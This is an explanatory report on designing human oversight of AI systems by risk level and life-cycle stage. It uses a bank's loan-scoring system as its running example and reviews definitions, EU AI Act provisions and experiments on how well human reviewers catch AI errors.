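# Combining human oversight of AI systems by risk level and life-cycle stage

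## What human oversight is, and why one fixed rule does not suit every system

Human oversight of an AI system is deliberate monitoring, by people who can intervene, to reduce the system's risks. A radiologist exercises oversight by correcting an AI-written report on a patient. A developer does so by tracking a model's accuracy over several months and retraining the model when accuracy falls, and a hospital compliance officer does so by reading patients' reports and ordering the retraining. These people act at different times, on different information and with different powers. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which of them a given system needs, and when.

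The rest of this report uses the example of a loan-scoring system that a software company sells to a bank. The bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month. The system reads each applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score that largely determines whether the bank lends. The bank's figures are illustrative, not drawn from a real lender, and serve to make the arithmetic concrete. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, counts credit assessment among its high-risk uses. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

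### A working definition

The definition above condenses a longer one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields developed out of a 2025 seminar. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective, under this definition, if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

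Oversight must be deliberate, so a loan officer who happens to notice an odd score is not an overseer unless the bank has given her that job and trained her for it. The yardstick is stricter still, and Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of meeting it, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as when bank staff process applications by hand during an outage. Error detection means finding wrong scores while the system appears to be working normally. Synergy means correcting wrong scores and leaving right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either one alone. This takes restraint as well as alertness, since an officer who overrides good scores adds mistakes of her own.

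Some definitions are looser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the broad understanding of oversight as supervision by at least one person, who typically has authority to influence the system or its effects. Neither definition requires oversight to reduce harm, so a bank could satisfy either with an "approve" button that staff click without thinking. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) defines oversight more narrowly, as reviewing a system's past actions, and classes changing its outputs as control. The definition of Gaube and colleagues covers both, which suits a discussion of how to combine them.

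Monitoring, in that definition, means observing the system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a signal detection task: the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to act on. This can fail at three points. The cue may be missing, because the officer's screen shows the score but not the income figure that the system misread. The cue may be on the screen, but the officer may not notice it after reviewing forty files that morning. Or she may notice it but misinterpret it, taking a strangely low score as a sign of hidden debt when the cause is a data error.

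Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting the process, escalating a case or retraining the model. The overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The action must also be feasible at that moment, without unacceptable drawbacks. An officer may see a fault but lack permission to override the score, or she may have permission but also a daily quota of files, so that every override puts her behind. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the factors that undermine oversight.

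### Two organisations and a system that changes

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act distinguishes between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own scoring system and used it under its own name would be both.

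The same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an error rate alone is a poor measure of risk. A system that wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred poses a small risk when it handles modest overdrafts and a much larger one when it handles mortgages.

A system's risks also change over its life cycle, which here has six stages: design, testing, first release, routine use, update and retirement. The provider chooses the data and the method, then tests the system on past applications. The bank first uses it, perhaps in a few branches, and then runs it routinely. Later, the provider releases a new version, or the bank changes the score below which it refuses a loan. When the bank switches the system off, loans granted on its scores still have years to run.

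Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe one life cycle nested in another. The provider is responsible for the system from first deployment to decommissioning, and within that period the deployer goes through its own rounds of setting up, using and inspecting it. This nesting complicates oversight because the evidence of harm turns up at the bank, in complaints and defaults, but the provider usually controls retraining of the model.

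Both organisations also have to account for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It is much older than current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers have documented it well in aviation. Psychologists treat it mainly as a problem of attention. Suspected causes include tiredness, workload, task complexity, interface design, user training and whether the user has to answer for the outcome. The provider controls some of these, notably the interface and the instructions, and the bank controls others, such as the number of files per officer.

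People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a person's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to discount good outputs. At the bank, a warning on every screen that the score may be wrong could lead overseers to discount accurate scores.

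### Where a single rule fails

Suppose the bank requires an officer to approve every output for all its loans. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 applications a month takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly twelve full-time officers working 140 hours each. At one minute a file, the bank needs only slightly more than one officer. But an officer can hardly read the application in one minute, only the score, so the rule would lose most of its purpose.

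Recent evidence on this kind of clicking comes from software development. Claude Code is a tool in which an AI model writes and runs code, and by default it used to ask users for permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure is consistent with routine clicking but does not prove it. As the company itself writes, most of the commands were probably safe, so attentive users would also have approved a very high share. Anthropic was also explaining why it had dropped manual approval as the default. The figure may not carry over to loan officers either, since they judge other people's applications rather than their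 own projects.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without real judgement, is part of the decision process and not its overseer. They allow one person to hold both roles, but warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can end up as scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations. An officer with one minute per file could easily be blamed unfairly in this way.

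The bank might instead let the system decide and have an analyst watch a dashboard, which is far cheaper. But people are bad at watching passively for long periods, a limit that Gaube and colleagues describe as well documented. A fault may also be hard to see on the dashboard. Say the bank normally approves 6,000 of its 10,000 applications each month, and a fault makes the system wrongly refuse 100 self-employed applicants a month. The approval rate falls from 60% to 59%, which a slightly weaker batch of applications could also explain. If the analyst takes three months to become suspicious, the system will have wrongly refused 300 people by then.

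Later review, the checking of outputs after they have taken effect, would probably find the fault, since a reviewer can sample the refusals and go through each file properly. But it cannot stop a wrong decision from taking effect, and Baum and Laux describe it as a correction aimed at the system's future behaviour. The bank can still offer loans to the 300 applicants, but some will have lost the house they wanted to buy. Applicants whom the system wrongly accepted may be worse off, with months of debt they could not afford.

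Other systems fit these rules even less well. A car's automatic emergency braking acts too fast for anyone to approve or veto it, though Baum and Laux observe that people can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "impossible by construction" to approve every action of an AI agent that plans and carries out a long task.

### Combining the forms

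The usual approach is to combine several forms of oversight and choose how much of each to use based on the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups, monitor the system's operation more generally, and set objectives and review overall performance themselves. This mix can vary along three dimensions.

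Human oversight of an AI system can vary by layer, risk and life-cycle stage. At a bank that uses AI for lending, loan officers look at single applications, a risk team looks for patterns across thousands of them, and compliance staff check that the bank meets its legal duties. The bank can have officers read every mortgage application but let the system approve small overdrafts automatically. Officers might check every decision in the first weeks after release, fewer once the system has a track record, and more again after an update.

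Practitioners already think about the third dimension in this way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews in which nearly everyone described human approval as the current default and many expected a move towards supervision. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. These interviews describe plans and expectations, so they cannot show that the release is safe. It may also cause problems later. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI erodes the expertise needed to oversee it, and officers who have not assessed a loan by hand for two years will be poorly prepared when an update goes wrong. Some organisations are also not free to relax oversight. In a defence case from the same interviews, national law requires human responsibility for lethal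 decisions, however capable the system is.

A single rule is easy to explain and check, and everyone knows who was supposed to look at the file. Combining forms of oversight makes this less clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. At the bank, officers might likewise assume that the risk team would catch any systematic fault, while the risk team assumed that officers read the files. A combination therefore requires a written division of tasks, which a single rule hardly needs.

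### The 2019 guidelines

Much of the vocabulary of human oversight is older than AI regulation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person had to prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses were used to train the model further.

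The idea of mixing forms of oversight entered European policy with *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's appointed High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019 after more than 500 comments on a draft. Human agency and oversight came first among the guidelines' seven requirements. Organisations could achieve oversight through three approaches, in which, roughly, people approve outputs (human-in-the-loop), supervise a running system (human-on-the-loop), or decide whether and how to use it (human-in-command). A self-assessment checklist followed in July 2020.

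The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day, endorsed the seven requirements and stressed that the guidelines were non-binding. It said that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It also tied the amount of supervision to the possible harm, noting that a system suggesting an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one misdiagnosing a cancer. It repeated the group's principle that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs.

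If the bank decides 9,000 of its 10,000 applications without human review, the provider should test the system more thoroughly before release, and the bank should have stricter rules about who may change it or switch it off. The principle does not specify how much extra testing makes up for less human review. Testing before release can also miss problems that arise later, when the economy changes or applicants learn to adapt to the system. A proportionality rule has since become law for high-risk systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

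## Approving, intervening, reviewing later and setting limits in advance

An organisation can match oversight to risk only if it can tell forms of oversight apart, and the usual terms make this hard. Baum and Laux note that people use "human-in-the-loop" both for an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least sure about and for a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The learning system needs the annotator's labels, but the hiring process can run without the manager ever looking at it. Baum and Laux therefore ask what it takes for an output to occur, rather than whether a person is in or on the loop.

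### Gates and switches

They define a person as being in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce an output without her contribution, and they compare her to a gate. For example, a loan officer is in the loop if no offer or refusal goes out until she approves it. She is not in the loop if she is consulted but the decision goes out whether or not she replies.

A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs when nobody outside it intervenes, but she can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. Besides the outputs, she can act on the AI system, a colleague's screen, the colleague or the organisation's rules. For example, a branch manager acts on the loop when she notices that one officer approves everything and moves that officer to other work, even though she changes no scores.

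Approval and intervention differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At ten minutes a file, a bank officer gets through 42 files in a seven-hour day. If she is ill for a day and nobody replaces her, a bank that requires her approval keeps 42 applicants waiting, while one that only gives her until the evening to veto each decision lets 42 decisions take effect unread. Applicants will complain about the wait, but nobody may notice that nobody checked the decisions.

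An officer on the loop may also choose to do nothing because she has read a file and agrees with the score. The outcome is then the same as if she had not looked. Baum and Laux still give her some credit for paying attention, because she would have stopped a faulty score, and they think much of effective oversight consists of such watching. When she intervenes, she becomes as necessary to that outcome as an approver would be, though an approver is necessary to every outcome.

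### During operation, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control by timing. In synchronous control, a person watches the system run and can step in before an output takes effect. Only synchronous control lets someone on the loop change an individual decision before it has consequences.

In asynchronous control, a person reviews the system's decisions later, through daily logs or a weekly audit, then adjusts the system's parameters or has the provider retrain it. Such review is aimed at future behaviour, so the common case of reversing a single decision after it has taken effect does not fit this definition neatly. For example, a bank that finds a wrong refusal in March's files can reverse it in April and offer the loan. A reviewer should have the power to order both the reversal for that applicant and the correction to the system for later applicants.

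Anticipatory control means setting limits in advance. The bank might bar the system from lending more than €20,000 to one person, or more than €2 million in a day, so that nobody has to watch for breaches as they happen. Every design choice constrains later behaviour, so Baum and Laux add three conditions that separate such limits from ordinary design. People must set the limit for a live process, aim it at a particular context of use, and be able to revise it after seeing how the system behaves. A lending cap that the bank reconsiders every quarter qualifies, but one that nobody can revise during the system's life counts as ordinary design. The EU AI Act is less strict. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes built-in constraints that the system cannot override among its oversight measures, and does not require anyone to revise them.

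Baum and Laux treat setting limits as a different kind of control, because the overseer asks whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, not whether a given decision was acceptable. They conjecture that it may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast or too opaquely for anyone to follow, but they leave developing this idea to later work. A limit stops only what its author foresaw. The €20,000 cap would not help self-employed applicants whom the system wrongly refuses.

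Other writers divide the timeline differently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates design time, run time and inspection time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. Its real-time measures include confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions and adjustable boundaries on what an agent may do. On the causal account, these measures differ considerably. If the responsible employee is at lunch, a confirmation prompt holds up a payment and a boundary works as usual, but an undo function has no effect until she comes back.

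### The older labels and the levels of automation

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines define the same terms differently. Their text, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defines human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". This requires only that a human be able to intervene, not that human action be necessary. An officer who may veto any loan but need not look at it is therefore in the loop under the guidelines, but on the loop for Baum and Laux. The guidelines define human-on-the-loop as the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor operation, which includes design work that the causal account leaves out.

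The older labels remain in official use. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), repeats all three in a non-binding guide to the AI Act's oversight article. Its description of human command includes deciding not to use a system in a given situation, fixing how much discretion staff have, and making sure that someone can disregard a decision. These have different causal roles, since fixing discretion sets a limit in advance and disregarding a decision is an intervention during operation. The causal account covers only systems in operation, so it leaves out a board's decision never to buy the system. "In command" is therefore best understood as a label for authority, which a person may exercise at any of these points.

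Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "in the loop" in yet another sense. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, people in the loop are actively engaged and directly control the system. An officer who signs every file unread would hardly meet that description, though she is in the loop under the causal definition. If a bank promises "a human in the loop" in its policy, it could mean that someone must approve, may intervene, or is paying attention.

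*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It describes the division of work on a ten-level scale, with the machine's authority growing at each level. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux object that this step looks like any other on the scale, even though it replaces required approval with a chance to intervene.

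Baum and Laux are right about the causal structure, but it does not determine how many errors people catch. Suppose the bank gives officers three days to veto each decision, and they read every file. The results will be much like those of an approval rule. If the officers have only two seconds, they will have almost no effect. The length of the window is a matter of degree, and here it affects the results more than the category does. Baum and Laux call their taxonomy complementary to scales of this kind.

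### Sign-offs, batches and brakes

Of the hard cases, a routine sign-off is the easiest to classify. If the law or the bank's rules require a signature before a refusal takes effect, the signature is a gate, however little thought the signatory gives it. If the refusal would take effect anyway, she is on the loop. The classification does not reflect the quality of her work.

Batch release is harder to classify. Suppose the bank holds each day's decisions until six o'clock for an officer to review. Baum and Laux treat review before release as synchronous control "with latency", since their test is whether the officer can act before a decision takes effect, regardless of how many hours have passed. But their own example is decisions "released only after batch review", and their rule on sign-offs seems to make that a gate. The officer is in the loop if the decisions stay in the queue until she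 releases them, and on the loop if they go out at six even when she hasn't turned up.

One machine can need several labels, as in Baum and Laux's example of a car. The driver must confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses the route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. The driver can control emergency braking only in advance, through the sensitivity setting. If nobody could ever change that setting, it would be part of the design.

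The label therefore applies to a process, not a machine, so anyone using it must first name the process. This distinction is useful for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that software trace which planned actions depend on one another, so that an agent waiting for approval of one action can continue with those that do not depend on it. For example, an agent preparing a mortgage could keep collecting documents while the offer waits for an officer's approval.

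### Does approving count as overseeing?

Baum and Laux draw a surprising conclusion from their definitions: human oversight is always an on-the-loop role. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To oversee a process is to monitor it and to intervene when necessary.
2. This role lies outside the chain of causes that produces outputs by default.
3. A person in the loop is part of that chain, since no output occurs without her.
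4. So nobody oversees a process merely by being in its loop, and whoever does oversee it is, in that capacity, on the loop.

The first premise fits most definitions of oversight, and the third follows from the meaning of "in the loop". The argument depends mostly on the second, which Baum and Laux support with little beyond saying that it holds by definition. Their formal definition of an overseer requires a person who is systematically prepared, can consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, and does so to reduce the system's risks substantially. It does not mention standing outside anything, so a trained officer who reads each file and declines to sign the bad ones seems to qualify. She could also meet the four conditions for effective oversight that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* takes from earlier work: the power to affect outcomes, an adequate understanding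 of the situation, self-control and the right intentions.

Baum and Laux's example of someone thoughtlessly clicking "approve" shows that a person can approve without overseeing. Approving may still be a way of overseeing in other cases, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes human-in-the-loop as a common approach to oversight.

*Article 14* of the AI Act is a sharper counterexample. It generally forbids deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two people have separately confirmed it. *Recital 73* calls this gate an "enhanced human oversight requirement".

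Baum and Laux could best reply by separating the matching from the decision to act on a match. The system produces a match whether or not anyone confirms it, so the two verifiers stand outside the matching and correct it. Their approval is required only for acting on the match. This preserves the conclusion, but the same reasoning applies to almost any approval step. The loan system also produces its score before the officer approves anything, so she too could count as being on the loop of the scoring. The argument then no longer excludes approval from oversight.

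A weaker claim, that an approval step does not by itself provide oversight, still holds. The Act's wording is consistent with this, since it requires the two confirmations "in addition" to measures that let people monitor, override and stop the system. Baum and Laux say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms, so a broader legal usage does not refute them. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, an officer who approves loans can also be an overseer, provided oversight is her assigned task and she can reject the scores she monitors.

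### When one person decides and oversees

Many banks would have the same officer decide on loans with the help of the score and notice when the scores go wrong. Baum and Laux accept that she may be the only plausible overseer. Running the process makes her familiar with it and keeps her engaged, but also exposes her to conflicts of interest and automation bias. If she approved 200 loans last month based on the scores, reporting a fault in them means admitting that some of her own decisions were probably wrong.

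Gaube and colleagues place work done with the AI in a "task layer" and supervision of that work in an "oversight layer". In their example of AI that looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologists who review its flags and make the diagnosis belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits their decisions belongs to the oversight layer. Elsewhere they count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as a real-time overseer. The two examples are compatible only if the hospital's assignment of tasks determines who is overseeing, not the person's profession or the act of correcting.

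Baum and Laux offer two remedies for an officer who must do both jobs. The organisation can add an independent overseer at another level, or it can design the system to show where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. For instance, the bank could calculate each applicant's affordability with a simple formula that does not use the score, and alert the officer when her decision differs from the formula's result. Baum and Laux do not test either remedy, and they expect both to reduce the conflict but not remove it.

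### Whether the judgement is independent

A person outside the process may still lack an independent view of it. Baum and Laux treat this independence as a second dimension, separate from causal position. In what they call complementary intelligence, the person and the system each produce a judgement separately, and someone then combines the two. In hybrid intelligence, the person's judgement depends on how the system represents the situation. The test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means.

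Either kind of judgement can occur in either causal position:

- A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case is in the loop and judges independently.
- A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay is in the loop, but could not form the same judgement without the overlay.
- An operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and draws on her own knowledge of logistics is on the loop and judges independently.
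- A clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care is on the loop, but long use of the system may have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger.

Baum and Laux say the distinctions in this list are a matter of degree. Their judge is a doubtful case. They cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk scores systematically altered people's decisions, and sometimes made them worse or less fair. So a judge who could in principle have reached her own view may not have done so after seeing the score.

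A check adds little if the checker shares the system's fault. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* follows Baum and Laux in holding that effective assessment requires judgement at least partly independent of the system. For example, the bank's system has a fault that makes it wrongly refuse 100 self-employed applicants a month. An officer who has worked with its scores for two years may have learned from them to treat irregular income as a warning sign. If so, she could read all 100 files carefully and still agree with every refusal. Giving her more time, or moving her from approval to veto, would not help.

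An officer has a better chance of catching the error if, before seeing the score, she uses the bank statements to work out what the applicant can repay. But her judgment is still only partly independent of the system's. If the statements omit a debt, both will get the case wrong, and she would need another source, such as a credit register, to find out.

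## How often human overseers catch an AI system's errors

An officer with an independent view of a loan can still fail to correct a decision based on a wrong score. She may have no cue that the score is wrong, overlook or misread the cue, or be unable to act on it. Small weaknesses at each of these steps add up to a larger chance that the error goes uncorrected.

Suppose 90% of a bank's wrong scores leave a visible trace in the file. Officers notice 80% of those traces, correctly interpret 80% of the ones they notice, and can act on 90% of the errors they understand. The bank then corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 52%, of its wrong scores. Although each step succeeds at least 80% of the time, the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers let through, is about 48%. Training might help officers notice and interpret more traces, but it cannot give them information that is missing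 from the screen, such as an income figure.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

An overseer who objects to every output misses no errors, so a miss rate alone does not show how well an overseer detects them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and objecting to a correct output is a false alarm. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity (how well they can detect errors) from their response bias (how readily they report an error on given evidence).

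Suppose two officers each review 1,000 files, and the system has scored 50 of them wrongly:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary officer | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| Suspicious officer | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 232 of 950 |

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. Both officers have a d′ of about 1.5, so the suspicious officer is no better at telling wrong scores from right ones. She needs less evidence to object, so she catches ten more errors but also makes 137 more needless objections. A memo telling staff to be more critical may only make them object on less evidence. Adding a credit register to the screen could raise d′.

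Counting the errors that overseers catch also requires agreement on what an error is. Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose the bank refuses self-employed applicants more often than employees. Many of those refusals are errors if fairness means equal approval rates, but perhaps none are if it means equal treatment of people who are equally likely to repay.

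### Three tests of success

Suppose that every objection by the ordinary officer reverses the decision. She corrects 30 wrong decisions and reverses 95 right ones, so the bank gets 885 of 1,000 right, compared with 950 for the system alone. Her objections make the bank less accurate even though she is much better than chance at spotting errors, objecting to 60% of wrong scores and only 10% of right ones.

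If an AI system errs at rate p, a human overseer's review raises accuracy only if H × p is greater than F × (1 − p), where H is the share of wrong scores she catches and F is the share of correct scores she mistakenly flags as wrong. If 5% of scores are wrong and she catches 60% of them, her false-alarm rate (F) has to stay below about 3.2%. The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves.

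Accuracy is a crude measure of oversight because it counts all mistakes equally. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, and by that standard, stopping 30 ruinous loans may justify wrongly refusing 95 overdrafts. The bank can also review a flagged file again instead of reversing the decision at once, so that a false alarm takes time but doesn't necessarily lead to a mistake.

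Officers and the system together can also be more accurate than the system alone but less accurate than officers alone. If the system gets 80% of files right, officers working alone get 90% right, and the combination gets 85% right, then adding officers to the system helps, but the bank would get even more files right by dropping the system.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines "synergy" as a human-AI combination performing better than both the human alone and the AI alone, and "human augmentation" as the combination performing better than the human alone. Augmentation is a reason to give officers the system's scores, but it does not show that the system needs an officer, because that requires a comparison with the system alone.

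### Physicians with wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine, and one of them allows a comparison of physicians alone, physicians with an AI system, and the system alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of those decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answer every time.

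Physicians told CORA's good advice from its bad advice better than chance. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). Part of the difference between these rates may reflect how confident physicians were in their own answers. Physicians did worse than CORA mostly because they distrusted it, rejecting correct advice 61 times and wrong advice only 31 times.

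Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so the citations may not have caused the difference. The pattern is still a concern for a bank that lists "reasons" next to each score, because reviewers may accept a wrong score when the reasons seem to support it.

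In other studies, researchers planted the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

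The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it can be, because wrong recommendations lowered their diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

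How an AI system presents its answer may matter as much as the overseer's experience. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, most of them with help from GPT-4. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%. Among radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, 63% to 80% matched the wrong one at the top. Some would have made the same mistake without help. The cases GPT-4 got wrong, between four and seven of the 20, also differed partly from format to format, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

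A trial with pathologists had much more reassuring results, but they reflect the AI model's accuracy more than how well pathologists catch its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy got worse after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. The model was wrong in just 120 of those observations. In 12 observations, or one for every ten wrong predictions, a pathologist adopted the model's wrong answer in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm.

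### Professionals with discriminatory advice

The experiment closest to the bank's situation studied hiring and lending decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

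About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. They lost that preference with the fair model and discriminated against women with the generic one, which also shifted their choices against Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

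Participants did not follow either model blindly. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They objected often, but not specifically to the discriminatory advice, so an auditor who saw only how often they overrode the model might have mistaken them for vigilant overseers.

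The experiment has an important limit as a test of oversight, because nobody asked these professionals to prevent discrimination and their pay rewarded choosing good performers. It shows what people do by default with a system they have been warned about, so a trained overseer with a clear assignment might do better. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A bank that wants officers to catch unfair scores would have to make that part of their job.

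### Averages over many experiments

The usual historical baseline is the work of Vaccaro and colleagues, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says covers 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them typically led to losses on decision tasks but tended to produce gains on tasks that involved creating content. The combination beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

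The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they tested systems far weaker than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss had already disappeared in the 2022 and 2023 studies, which showed no overall effect.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, supports part of the original result with an almost entirely different and more recent set of studies. It again found that AI improved human performance without producing synergy. The improvement over people working alone was larger where the AI outperformed them. This is compatible with the 2024 finding, because people who are less accurate than the AI have more to gain from its help but also more chances to replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

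The 2024 results do not support the inference by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. If a system's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, and the accuracy of the human and system together rises from 82% to 90%, the combination is now less accurate than the system alone, but applicants still get better decisions than before.

These averages are only indirect evidence about oversight. Much of the research tests people who receive a suggestion to help them decide, rather than people assigned to watch for errors. It also measures average performance, which can improve even while people still miss the most harmful errors.

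### Attention over months and years

The medical experiments above were short. Chanda and colleagues planned for 20 to 30 minutes and the trial in Pakistan allowed 75, whereas a loan officer may work with the same system for years. Errors were also common in most of these experiments, occurring in up to half of the cases, while a loan officer may rarely see one.

At 42 files a day and an error rate of 5%, she sees about two wrong scores a day. If the provider cuts the rate to 0.5%, she sees about one a week. Fewer applicants are harmed, but she gets less practice at catching errors and has less reason to expect one in the next file. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists declining vigilance after repeated accurate outputs as one way human-AI collaboration can fail.

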